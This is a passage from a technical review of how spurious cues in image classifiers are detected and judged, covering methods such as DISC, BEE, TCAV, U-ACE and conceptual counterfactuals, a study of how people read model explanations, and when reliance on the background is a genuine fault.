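DISC then blends pictures of the flagged concept into training photographs from other classes, for example by adding faint images of beds to photographs of dogs. This weakens the link between beds and cats without removing beds from the training set. The table compares DISC with ordinary training and with Sagawa and colleagues' method, which uses group labels.

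| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Sagawa and colleagues' method | DISC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Worst-group accuracy | 62.1% | 66.0% | 73.5% |
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 63.7% | 90.6% | 88.7% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Worst-group accuracy | 32.3% | 30.8% | 36.1% |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | AUC | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.551 |

The improvement on skin lesions is large, but an AUC of 0.551 is only slightly better than guessing. The ordinary network did worse than guessing, which can happen when misleading associations reverse in the test images.

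The flagged concepts did not always name the spurious cue itself. On the skin images, "dotted", "stripes" and "stained" scored highest. Wu and colleagues match these to gel bubbles, rulers and ink, which were not in their list of concepts. When they removed "bed" and "sofa" from the list for MetaShift, the method flagged "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley", and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. A related concept can therefore be good enough to correct the network, but someone reading the list might look for the wrong objects.

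In one comparison, Wu and colleagues calculated the sensitivities once, from a finished network, instead of updating them during training. On the satellite and skin images, this version did worse than one that blended in randomly chosen concepts. The researchers explain that correcting the strongest cues can strengthen others. The result also suggests caution in using a single calculation to check an existing classifier.

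A more serious problem is that clusters within one collection are not the settings where people use the classifier. A program may separate photographs of computer mice on desks from other photographs of mice simply because they look different. The influence of "desk" could then vary greatly between clusters, and the method could call it spurious even though desks are equally good evidence of a mouse in every office. The method could also miss a spurious cue. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if a bed appears in every photograph of a cat, the method cannot tell whether the cat or the bed is the stable concept.

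### Relation to the class name

The meaning of the class name can help when the training photographs never show the cue and the object apart. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* introduced BEE, a method that compares a classifier's learned weights with the meanings of words.

CLIP represents images and text in the same form, so the text "fire truck" can serve as the initial weights for the class "fire truck". Training on ImageNet then shifts these weights towards whatever helps to predict the label. Another program writes captions for the training images and extracts phrases from them. BEE discards every phrase related in meaning to a class and ranks the rest by

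score of phrase *i* for class *k* = *w_k* · *m_i* − (lowest value of *w* · *m_i* for any class)

where *w_k* is the list of weights for the class and *m_i* is CLIP's representation of the phrase. A phrase scores highly if it fits the weights of one class much better than those of another. For "fire truck", the highest-ranking phrase was "firefighter spraying".

The researchers tested some of these cues on generated images. They produced 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firefighters, and checked them by hand. The classifier recognised the peafowl in all of the first set but only 5.3% of the second, and it labelled 93.4% of the second set "fire truck". A smaller test with another image generator showed a weaker effect in the same direction. Accuracy fell from 100% to 50% when a firefighter was present, and all the wrong answers were "fire truck".

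BEE can find a cue even when it accompanies every training image of a class, because BEE also uses the meaning of the class name, such as "waterbird". To test this, the researchers removed all the waterbirds on land and landbirds on water from the Waterbirds training set. Ordinary training then gave 43.2% accuracy on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues' method gave 38.9%, since the groups it would have emphasised were gone. Discouraging the classifier from using the phrases BEE found raised accuracy to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% for random phrases.

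However, the rule relies on the assumption that a concept unrelated to the class name should not affect the answer. A desk is not a kind of mouse, so BEE would treat it as a possible spurious cue even where desks are reliable evidence. The filter is also imperfect. The phrases for "bald eagle" include "osprey", a similar bird, and those for "coffeemaker" include "kettle". A classifier might confuse these objects with the target, but they are not part of its usual surroundings. For "doormat", one phrase is "floor with a welcome", which probably describes the doormat itself.

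### Where the rules contradict each other

Water often appears with ships, so Chen and colleagues' rule would call it causal if a network also gives it a high weight, whereas Canizales and colleagues call it spurious. Neither group checked whether the network labels an empty sea "ship".

The table shows how each rule would classify three cues. Only the result for the feeder under the co-occurrence rule comes from an experiment with that rule.

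| Cue and label | Sufficient without the object | Weight and co-occurrence | Stability between clusters | Relation to the class name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, "wolf" | Spurious: huskies in snow became "wolves" | Causal: every wolf in the training set stood in snow | No verdict: wolves never appeared without snow | Spurious |
| Feeder, "hummingbird" | Spurious: empty feeders became "hummingbirds" | Spurious | Spurious if its influence varies | Spurious |
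| Water, "ship" | Spurious only if an empty sea becomes "ship" | Causal | Acceptable if its influence is steady | Spurious |

The most serious problem with the co-occurrence rule is that it would accept snow, the best-known spurious cue in the field, as supporting context for wolves. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by measuring co-occurrence in images from three collections. The rule gives the right answer if the additional collections contain many wolves without snow, so the result depends on which collections the researchers add.

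How often a cue co-occurs with a class also doesn't show how useful the cue is for identifying that class, because the cue may be just as common in other classes. If water is visible in 95% of ship photographs and 95% of lighthouse photographs, it cannot help to distinguish the two.

### Two questions behind one label

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "spurious" to answer two different questions. The first is how the model uses a concept, including how far the concept raises the score and whether it can replace the object. Researchers can answer this by testing the model. The second is whether the association between the concept and the object holds where people use the model. Answering this requires photographs from the place of use, however much researchers know about the model's weights.

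The rules combine these questions in different ways. Minimal sets describe the model, but a language model then classifies the concept as spurious or not based on its name. Chen and colleagues combine the model's weights with frequencies from existing collections. DISC measures how the training photographs would change the model, using clusters in place of real environments. BEE uses the model's weights and then the meaning of the class name, which is not directly about either question.

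The firefighter example shows why the two questions need separate answers. Firefighters do accompany fire trucks, probably in most places. The fault is that the classifier gives the firefighters more weight than a peafowl in full view. Of two published versions of ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, one recognised the peafowl in 30.1% of these images and the other in 80.1%. The association in the photographs was the same for both, so it cannot by itself explain the difference.

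A developer can compare the two answers on the same scale. If a desk raises the "mouse" logit by 3 relative to the "soap" logit, its influence is about right where desks are 20 times as common with mice as with soap, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Where desks are equally common with both, all 3 points are excess. This is only an estimate, since the desk may overlap with other cues.

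### A procedure for checking one cue

These tests can form a sequence, in which each step needs evidence that the previous one did not provide:

1. **Identify the cue.** Change the suspected concept in a few images and leave the rest alone. Try similar things too, because a concept vector named "snow" may respond to any pale ground.
2. **Show the cue without the target object.** Use the cue by itself and the cue beside objects from classes that the model might confuse with the target. Count how often the model gives the target's label. If this never happens in 100 varied photographs, the true rate for such photographs is probably below 3%.
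3. **Remove the cue and keep the object.** Do this separately for objects in full view and objects that are partly hidden. Make an edit of the same size elsewhere in the image, to see how much of the change comes from editing.
4. **Measure the association where people will use the model.** Find out how often the cue appears with the target and how often it appears with similar objects. Compare the logarithm of this ratio with the cue's effect on the logits.
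5. **Choose a remedy.** If the cue carries no information there, remove its influence. If it carries some information but can replace the object, reduce its influence. If its influence matches the evidence, leave it alone.
6. **Repeat the tests after any change.** Include partly hidden objects, which are the most likely to suffer.

The existing evidence from the husky experiment covers most of this sequence. The classifier responded to snow or any light area at the bottom of the picture, so "pale ground" describes the cue better than "snow". It labeled huskies in snow as wolves and a wolf without snow as a husky. The presence or absence of pale ground could therefore override the animal's own features, even when the animal was in full view.

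If a developer used the classifier in a region where 80% of wolves and 80% of huskies appear in snow, the ratio of those two rates would be 1 and its logarithm 0, so snow should have no influence. If it still does, the developer can add wolves without snow and huskies in snow to the training photographs, then test the classifier again on all four combinations of animal and background.

The evidence about fingers and "Band-Aid" is less complete. Singla and Feizi's noise test suggests that the classifier needed the surroundings in many photographs, but it does not show whether fingers are sufficient. To test that, a developer would need photographs of bare fingers and of fingers with other objects, such as a thimble, which is also an ImageNet class. Photographs of Band-Aids on a table, some partly covered, would show when the classifier needs the fingers.

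The fourth step could give different answers for different uses. Suppose fingers are visible in 60% of a photo library's pictures of plasters and 5% of its pictures of similar objects. The ratio is 12 and its natural logarithm is about 2.5, so fingers should raise the "Band-Aid" logit by roughly that amount.

The finger should not influence whether a classifier detects a plaster in a first-aid app that asks people to photograph an injured finger and checks whether they have covered the wound. Every picture of a plaster would include a finger, so the two would occur together even more often than in the photo library. But every picture of an uncovered wound would include a finger too, so a classifier that treated fingers as evidence of a plaster could report that an open wound was covered.

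## When explanations miss the cue or are misread

Someone has to suspect a cue before they can test it. Explanations are meant to help people spot suspicious cues, but they can omit a cue the classifier depends on or highlight a background that does no harm.

### Cues that the user does not know about

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a trained network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. To test whether explanations would help the engineer, the researchers built networks with similar faults.

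The researchers used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a background blur to the training images of a single class. To check that the network had learned the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many predictions switched to the class that carried the signal in training. They classed a network as faulty if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal. This test of sufficiency let them identify the faulty networks before they looked at any explanation.

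They tested attribution maps from four methods, TCAV, and training-point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. Three measures compare the resulting explanations:

- **Known signal:** how closely a faulty network's explanation of an image with the signal matches an ideal one that marks only the signal.
- **Cause for concern:** how similar the explanations of faulty and normal networks are for images without the signal. If they look alike, a user who sees only such images has no reason to be suspicious.
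- **False alarm:** how similar the two networks' explanations are for images with the signal. If they look alike, a user may blame a network that ignores it.

For attribution maps, the researchers treat a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

| Measure | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
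| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The maps marked the tag when it was in the image, but barely showed the blur. They also tended to mark the tag for normal networks, which did not use it.

The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. For three of the four methods, the similarity with the tag was below 0.4, so the maps of faulty and normal networks differed. But users could not tell from this difference that they should look for a tag that is not in the picture, and the maps of two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much.

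TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they were on its list of concepts, but not the blur. When the list contained only parts of the hand, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores of faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly. However, TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the maps.

For a test image with the signal, training-point ranking returned more training images with the signal when the network was faulty. The returned images also came from the correct class more often. People usually take this as a sign of a good network, so the fault could increase a user's confidence.

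### What 200 people made of the explanations

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only one of the two groups knew that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal classifier, not warned | Normal, warned | Faulty, not warned | Faulty, warned |
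|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations is effective for people who do not already know about the signal.

The explanations were of some use to people who had not been warned, who gave the faulty classifier a 4 without an explanation and a 3 with one. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered only the faulty classifier's score, but training-point ranking also lowered the normal classifier's, so it may have just made people more cautious. A 3 is still the middle of the scale, and a vaguely uneasy developer does not know what to fix. The students in the husky experiment were better at naming the cue, but they had seen a husky in snow labelled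 "wolf".

### A detector that reads what people cannot

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of a fault even when people fail to see it. They also criticised the earlier measures because, in a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, only slightly below the 1 scored by ideal heatmaps. That criticism may not fully apply to the original results. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two images of random noise, so the two teams probably calculated similarity differently.

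Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reader with a trained detector. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the detector to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. The explainer divergence score is the share of explanations that the detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

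The images came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. The cues were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The scores in the table are percentages.

| Images and cue | Heatmap | Influential training images | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9 | 88.7 | 71.5 |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1 | 88.1 | 70.7 |
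| dSprites, noise | 71.7 | 79.5 | 74.4 |
| 3dshapes, square | 100 | 67.5 | 59.5 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6 | 86.7 | 72.0 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7 | 70.3 | 56.9 |

On 3dshapes, the detector recognised every network that relied on the square, even from heatmaps of images that had no square and belonged to an unaffected class. People cannot see anything unusual in these heatmaps.

Concept extraction did worst in five of the six comparisons. One reason is that a short list of concepts contains far less information than a heatmap. Another is that a list that correctly reports "stripe" only when a stripe is present cannot expose the fault in images without one. Cardozo and colleagues found that even an ideal concept explanation would score only 75% for this reason. However, their method, Concept Model Extraction, uses a network's internal features to detect which concepts an image contains.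 It doesn't measure how those concepts affect the network's score, so the ranking may not hold for TCAV.

The detector also had an advantage over the engineer in the X-ray example, because it was trained on 140 networks, half of which had exactly the fault it was meant to detect. The cue was therefore hardly unknown. The experiment shows that the information exists, but someone with one network and no examples of the fault could not extract it this way.

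### When the right concept is on the list

Concept methods do much better when the list includes the cue. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, start from an image that a network has misclassified and look for a few concepts that would correct the answer if someone added or removed them. The method chooses the amounts *w* that minimise

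loss(correct label, *t*(*b*(*x*) + *w* · *C*)) + *α* · (sum of the sizes of all *w_i*) + *β* · (length of *w*)

Here *b*(*x*) is the network's internal representation of the image, *C* is the set of concept vectors, and *t* is the rest of the network. The loss is small when the network gives the correct label, and the other two terms keep the list of changes short. Limits on *w* stop the method from adding a concept that the image already contains. If adding "snow" turns a wrong answer into "dog", the network probably associates dogs with snow.

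Abid and colleagues trained 20 networks to recognise five kinds of animal. In each network's training images, one animal always appeared with a particular concept, such as snow. The network that had seen dogs only in snow recognised 76% of dogs in snow and 12% of other dogs. For each network, the researchers used 168 concepts to explain 50 errors on images without the planted concept. On average, the planted concept ranked among the top three for 95% of the errors, compared with about 2% expected by chance. The figure was 100% for dogs and snow and 70% for dogs and grass.

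A comparison with networks trained on more varied images mostly gave 0%, as it should. But "water" was still among the top three concepts for 66% of the bird errors, and "horse" for 50% of the dog errors. These may be false alarms, but the networks may also really rely on these concepts, because all of the networks were pretrained on ImageNet and could have learned the associations there.

In most of the 20 cases, the method found the cue once about a fifth of the training images contained the companion. But it needs errors to explain, and the classifier may not make any on a test set in which every dog stands in snow.

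### Searching a list of 2,000 words

In *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) tested a longer list of concepts on a naturally occurring fault. Their method, U-ACE, uses CLIP to measure how strongly each concept word applies to each image, then fits a weighted sum of these strengths to the logits of the network under study. Each weight measures the importance of its concept.

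With thousands of concepts, some will get a high weight by accident. U-ACE therefore shrinks the weight of any concept whose strength it cannot estimate reliably. In a simplified case, the importance of concept *k* is

*v_k* = (*u_k* · *q*) / (*u_k* · *u_k* + *λσ_k*²)

where *q* is the direction that determines the class score, *u_k* is the average concept vector, *σ_k*² is the noise in that vector, and *λ* sets the strength of the correction. If *u_k* equals *q* and has length 1, a concept without noise gets an importance of 1. With enough noise to make *λσ_k*² equal to 4, the importance drops to 0.2. An ordinary fit would give an average of 1 in both cases, but the noisy estimate could land far from it.

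Piratla and colleagues tested U-ACE on ResNet-18 with 40 ImageNet classes for which Salient ImageNet lists a cue outside the object, such as a door for "doormat". For each class, U-ACE ranked 2,020 words taken from notes by Salient ImageNet's annotators. The known cue was among the top 10 words for 25 classes, the top 25 for 33 and the top 50 for 36. Random lists of 50 words would include the cue for about one of the 40 classes.

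This is a strong result, but it measures only recall, the share of known cues that the method finds. The evidence for precision, the share of listed words that the network uses, is limited to a few examples, as Piratla and colleagues acknowledge. A developer with 50 words for each class would still have to work out which ones the network uses. The test also favoured the method because the words came from people who had already looked at the cues.

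### When the concept is missing

Abid and colleagues repeated their experiment without the planted concept on the list. For dogs trained with beds, the five leading concepts were "sofa", "dog", "bedclothes", "muzzle" and "headboard", which would lead most people to suspect the bed. For dogs trained with snow, they were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight". "Mountain" is a reasonable hint, but "car" could lead someone to test the wrong thing. For bears trained with chairs, the top two concepts were "food" and "candlestick".

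A list without the right concept can also make irrelevant concepts look extremely important. Piratla and colleagues analyse a case in which a score depends entirely on a direction *u* and the list has only two concepts, both of which point almost entirely in another direction, *v*. Suppose the first is 0.02*u* + 0.98*v* and the second 0.01*u* + 0.99*v*. The only weighted sum that reproduces the score is

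99 × (0.02*u* + 0.98*v*) − 98 × (0.01*u* + 0.99*v*) = *u*

An ordinary fit would therefore assign importances of 99 and −98 to two concepts that are almost unrelated to the score. U-ACE gives both a value near zero, which avoids misleading the reader but does not show what is missing.

A concept's measured importance also depends on which photographs are used to measure it. Piratla and colleagues explained one scene classifier with two sets of photographs and ranked the concepts from 0 to 1. Between the two sets, a concept's rank changed by an average of 0.41 under TCAV and 0.19 under U-ACE. The average change was also 0.41 when people had labelled the concepts by hand, so better concept vectors alone would not solve the problem. A concept that rarely appears in the photographs can seem unimportant even if the network depends on it.

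### Concepts that overlap with their surroundings

Many example pictures of snow also contain mountains, so the concept vectors for the two can overlap. Suppose a network's "dog" logit depends only on the snow direction, (1, 0), and the vector for "mountain" is (0.6, 0.8). A step towards "mountain" raises the logit 0.6 times as much as an equal step towards "snow". Because TCAV counts only whether the logit rises, both concepts would get the maximum score of 1, although the network uses nothing specific to mountains.

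The overlap can also involve the target object. In the experiment with dogs and snow, Abid and colleagues sometimes found "muzzle" or "dog" in the top two, ahead of the planted cue, which was one reason they reported three concepts instead of one. A reader who saw only the top concept might conclude that the network was responding to the dog.

### Cues without a place in the image

Methods that find concepts by cutting images into segments have particular trouble with cues that affect all or much of an image, such as the background blur. Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step of ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations), a method that groups similar segments into concepts. This step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

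A concept vector does not need a location, so concept-based explanations can cover cues such as colour if the list of concepts includes them. When Abid and colleagues gradually turned photographs of Granny Smith apples grey, the importance of "greenness" rose as the network became less likely to identify the apple.

They also examined a network that distinguishes 114 skin conditions. Its training data for allergic contact dermatitis had 259 images of the lightest skin types and only 24 of the darkest. In 23 of 24 errors on dark skin, the explanations listed dark skin as one of the three main obstacles to a correct answer. In two examples, maps from Grad-CAM++, a common attribution method, did not reveal the problem, because a heatmap shows only where a cue is. The result points to a gap in the training data, but does not by itself prove that the network uses skin colour as evidence against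 the disease. The network was right only 20% of the time overall, and it may have learned too little about how the condition looks on dark skin.

### Names and verdicts that depend on a person

People choose the concepts, collect the example pictures and decide which results to take seriously. Abid and colleagues note that their method sometimes suggested "water" or "ashcan" for skin images, probably because the vectors for these concepts resemble some texture that the concept list does not cover. They say users can easily discard such suggestions, but this is risky because an odd name may be the closest available match for a real cue. Wu and colleagues' method flagged "dotted" and "stained" on skin images, and a user who discarded those words would have missed the gel bubbles and the ink.

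Deciding whether a cue is spurious or useful context also takes judgement. Piratla and colleagues call the door an irrelevant feature for "doormat", but doormats often lie in front of doors, and another annotator might call the door useful context. Adebayo and colleagues define a spurious signal as one that predicts the label but has no meaningful connection to the process that generates the data, and they say that identifying one ultimately takes expertise in the subject. A radiologist can dismiss a hospital tag as spurious at once, but would have to think harder about a chest tube.

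### Highlighted backgrounds that the network does not use

Developers can also make the opposite mistake and treat every highlighted background as a defect. The highlighted region may have little to do with what the network learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the second, half of each had the watermark, and in the third, none did.

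The first group of networks clearly used the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 when the watermark matched the training pattern and 0.79 when it was equally common on cats and dogs. Yet all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all three groups. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance of the watermark area, while the training condition explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge filter, which does not depend on the network.

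Some of this highlighting may be justified. A network may need to detect a watermark to discount it, and the watermark slightly lowered the accuracy even of networks trained on images without watermarks. But a map that looks much the same in all three cases cannot show which network has the fault. Lapuschkin and colleagues used one of the five methods, with the same settings, to find the source tag on horse photographs. Their finding still holds because they also pasted the tag onto a car, and the classifier's answer changed.

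Attribution methods also assign importance to plain backgrounds. Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Context*, measured the share of an attribution map that falls outside the object. On ImageNet-9 images with the background blacked out, the share was still above 30%. They consider this a flaw in the methods, since black pixels carry no information. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had selected images in which the background covers more than 30% of the area, so a map spread evenly over the image would also exceed 30%. The edge between an object and a black background also reveals the object's shape.

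Comparisons between networks were more informative. With one attribution method, the background's share was above 60% for a ResNet-50 trained on the nine broad classes and below 40% for one trained on ImageNet. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues, who found a larger background gap after training on nine classes. But among correctly classified images, the share hardly changed when the object was placed on a background from another class, so it is a poor indicator of whether a particular background is suitable.

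### Background use that is not a defect

A network that uses the background is not necessarily at fault. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, using computer-generated images of 82 German traffic signs. In one version of the data, each sign stood where German traffic rules make it most likely, so wildlife warnings appeared in the countryside and warnings about children in towns. In the other version, the surroundings were random.

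Networks trained with realistic surroundings usually relied more on the background. For one ConvNeXt network, the share of importance on the sign itself fell from 65.9% to 63.3%. These networks were slightly more accurate on new images with realistic surroundings, although accuracy was already above 99%, which left little room for improvement. They mostly did worse when the surroundings were random, so relying on the background could help or hurt depending on the setting.

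The range of signs the network learned had a larger effect than the surroundings. For triangular signs, the share of importance on the sign was 58.3% when the network had learned all 82 signs and 65.7% when it had learned only triangular ones. Sielemann and colleagues suggest that a network which must tell triangles from circles needs to compare the sign with the background. The network for triangular signs also had only 25 classes to learn, which could explain some of the difference. Either way, a higher share on the background did not mean that training had gone wrong.

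### Clean maps that prove too little

A map that stays on the object can be just as misleading. In an example from Adhikari and colleagues, ResNet-50's predictions for a photograph of a sofa matched the scene, such as "lakeside", but the map for its top prediction highlighted the sofa. *Where Not to Learn* (2026), which trains networks to keep their attribution maps on the object, warns that a map matching the object does not prove that the network relies on the object.

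Researchers still draw this conclusion. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026) describes a network that identifies 20 tree species in Bangladesh from photographs of their bark. Because the photographs came from only a few places, the network could have learned to recognise the place instead of the species. The paper rules this out because the attribution maps fall on the trunk and not on foliage, sky or litter. However, it shows maps for only one correctly classified photograph per species, and differences in light or camera between places would change how the bark looks, so the network could recognise the place from the trunk. A test on trees from a place that was not in the training set would be more convincing.
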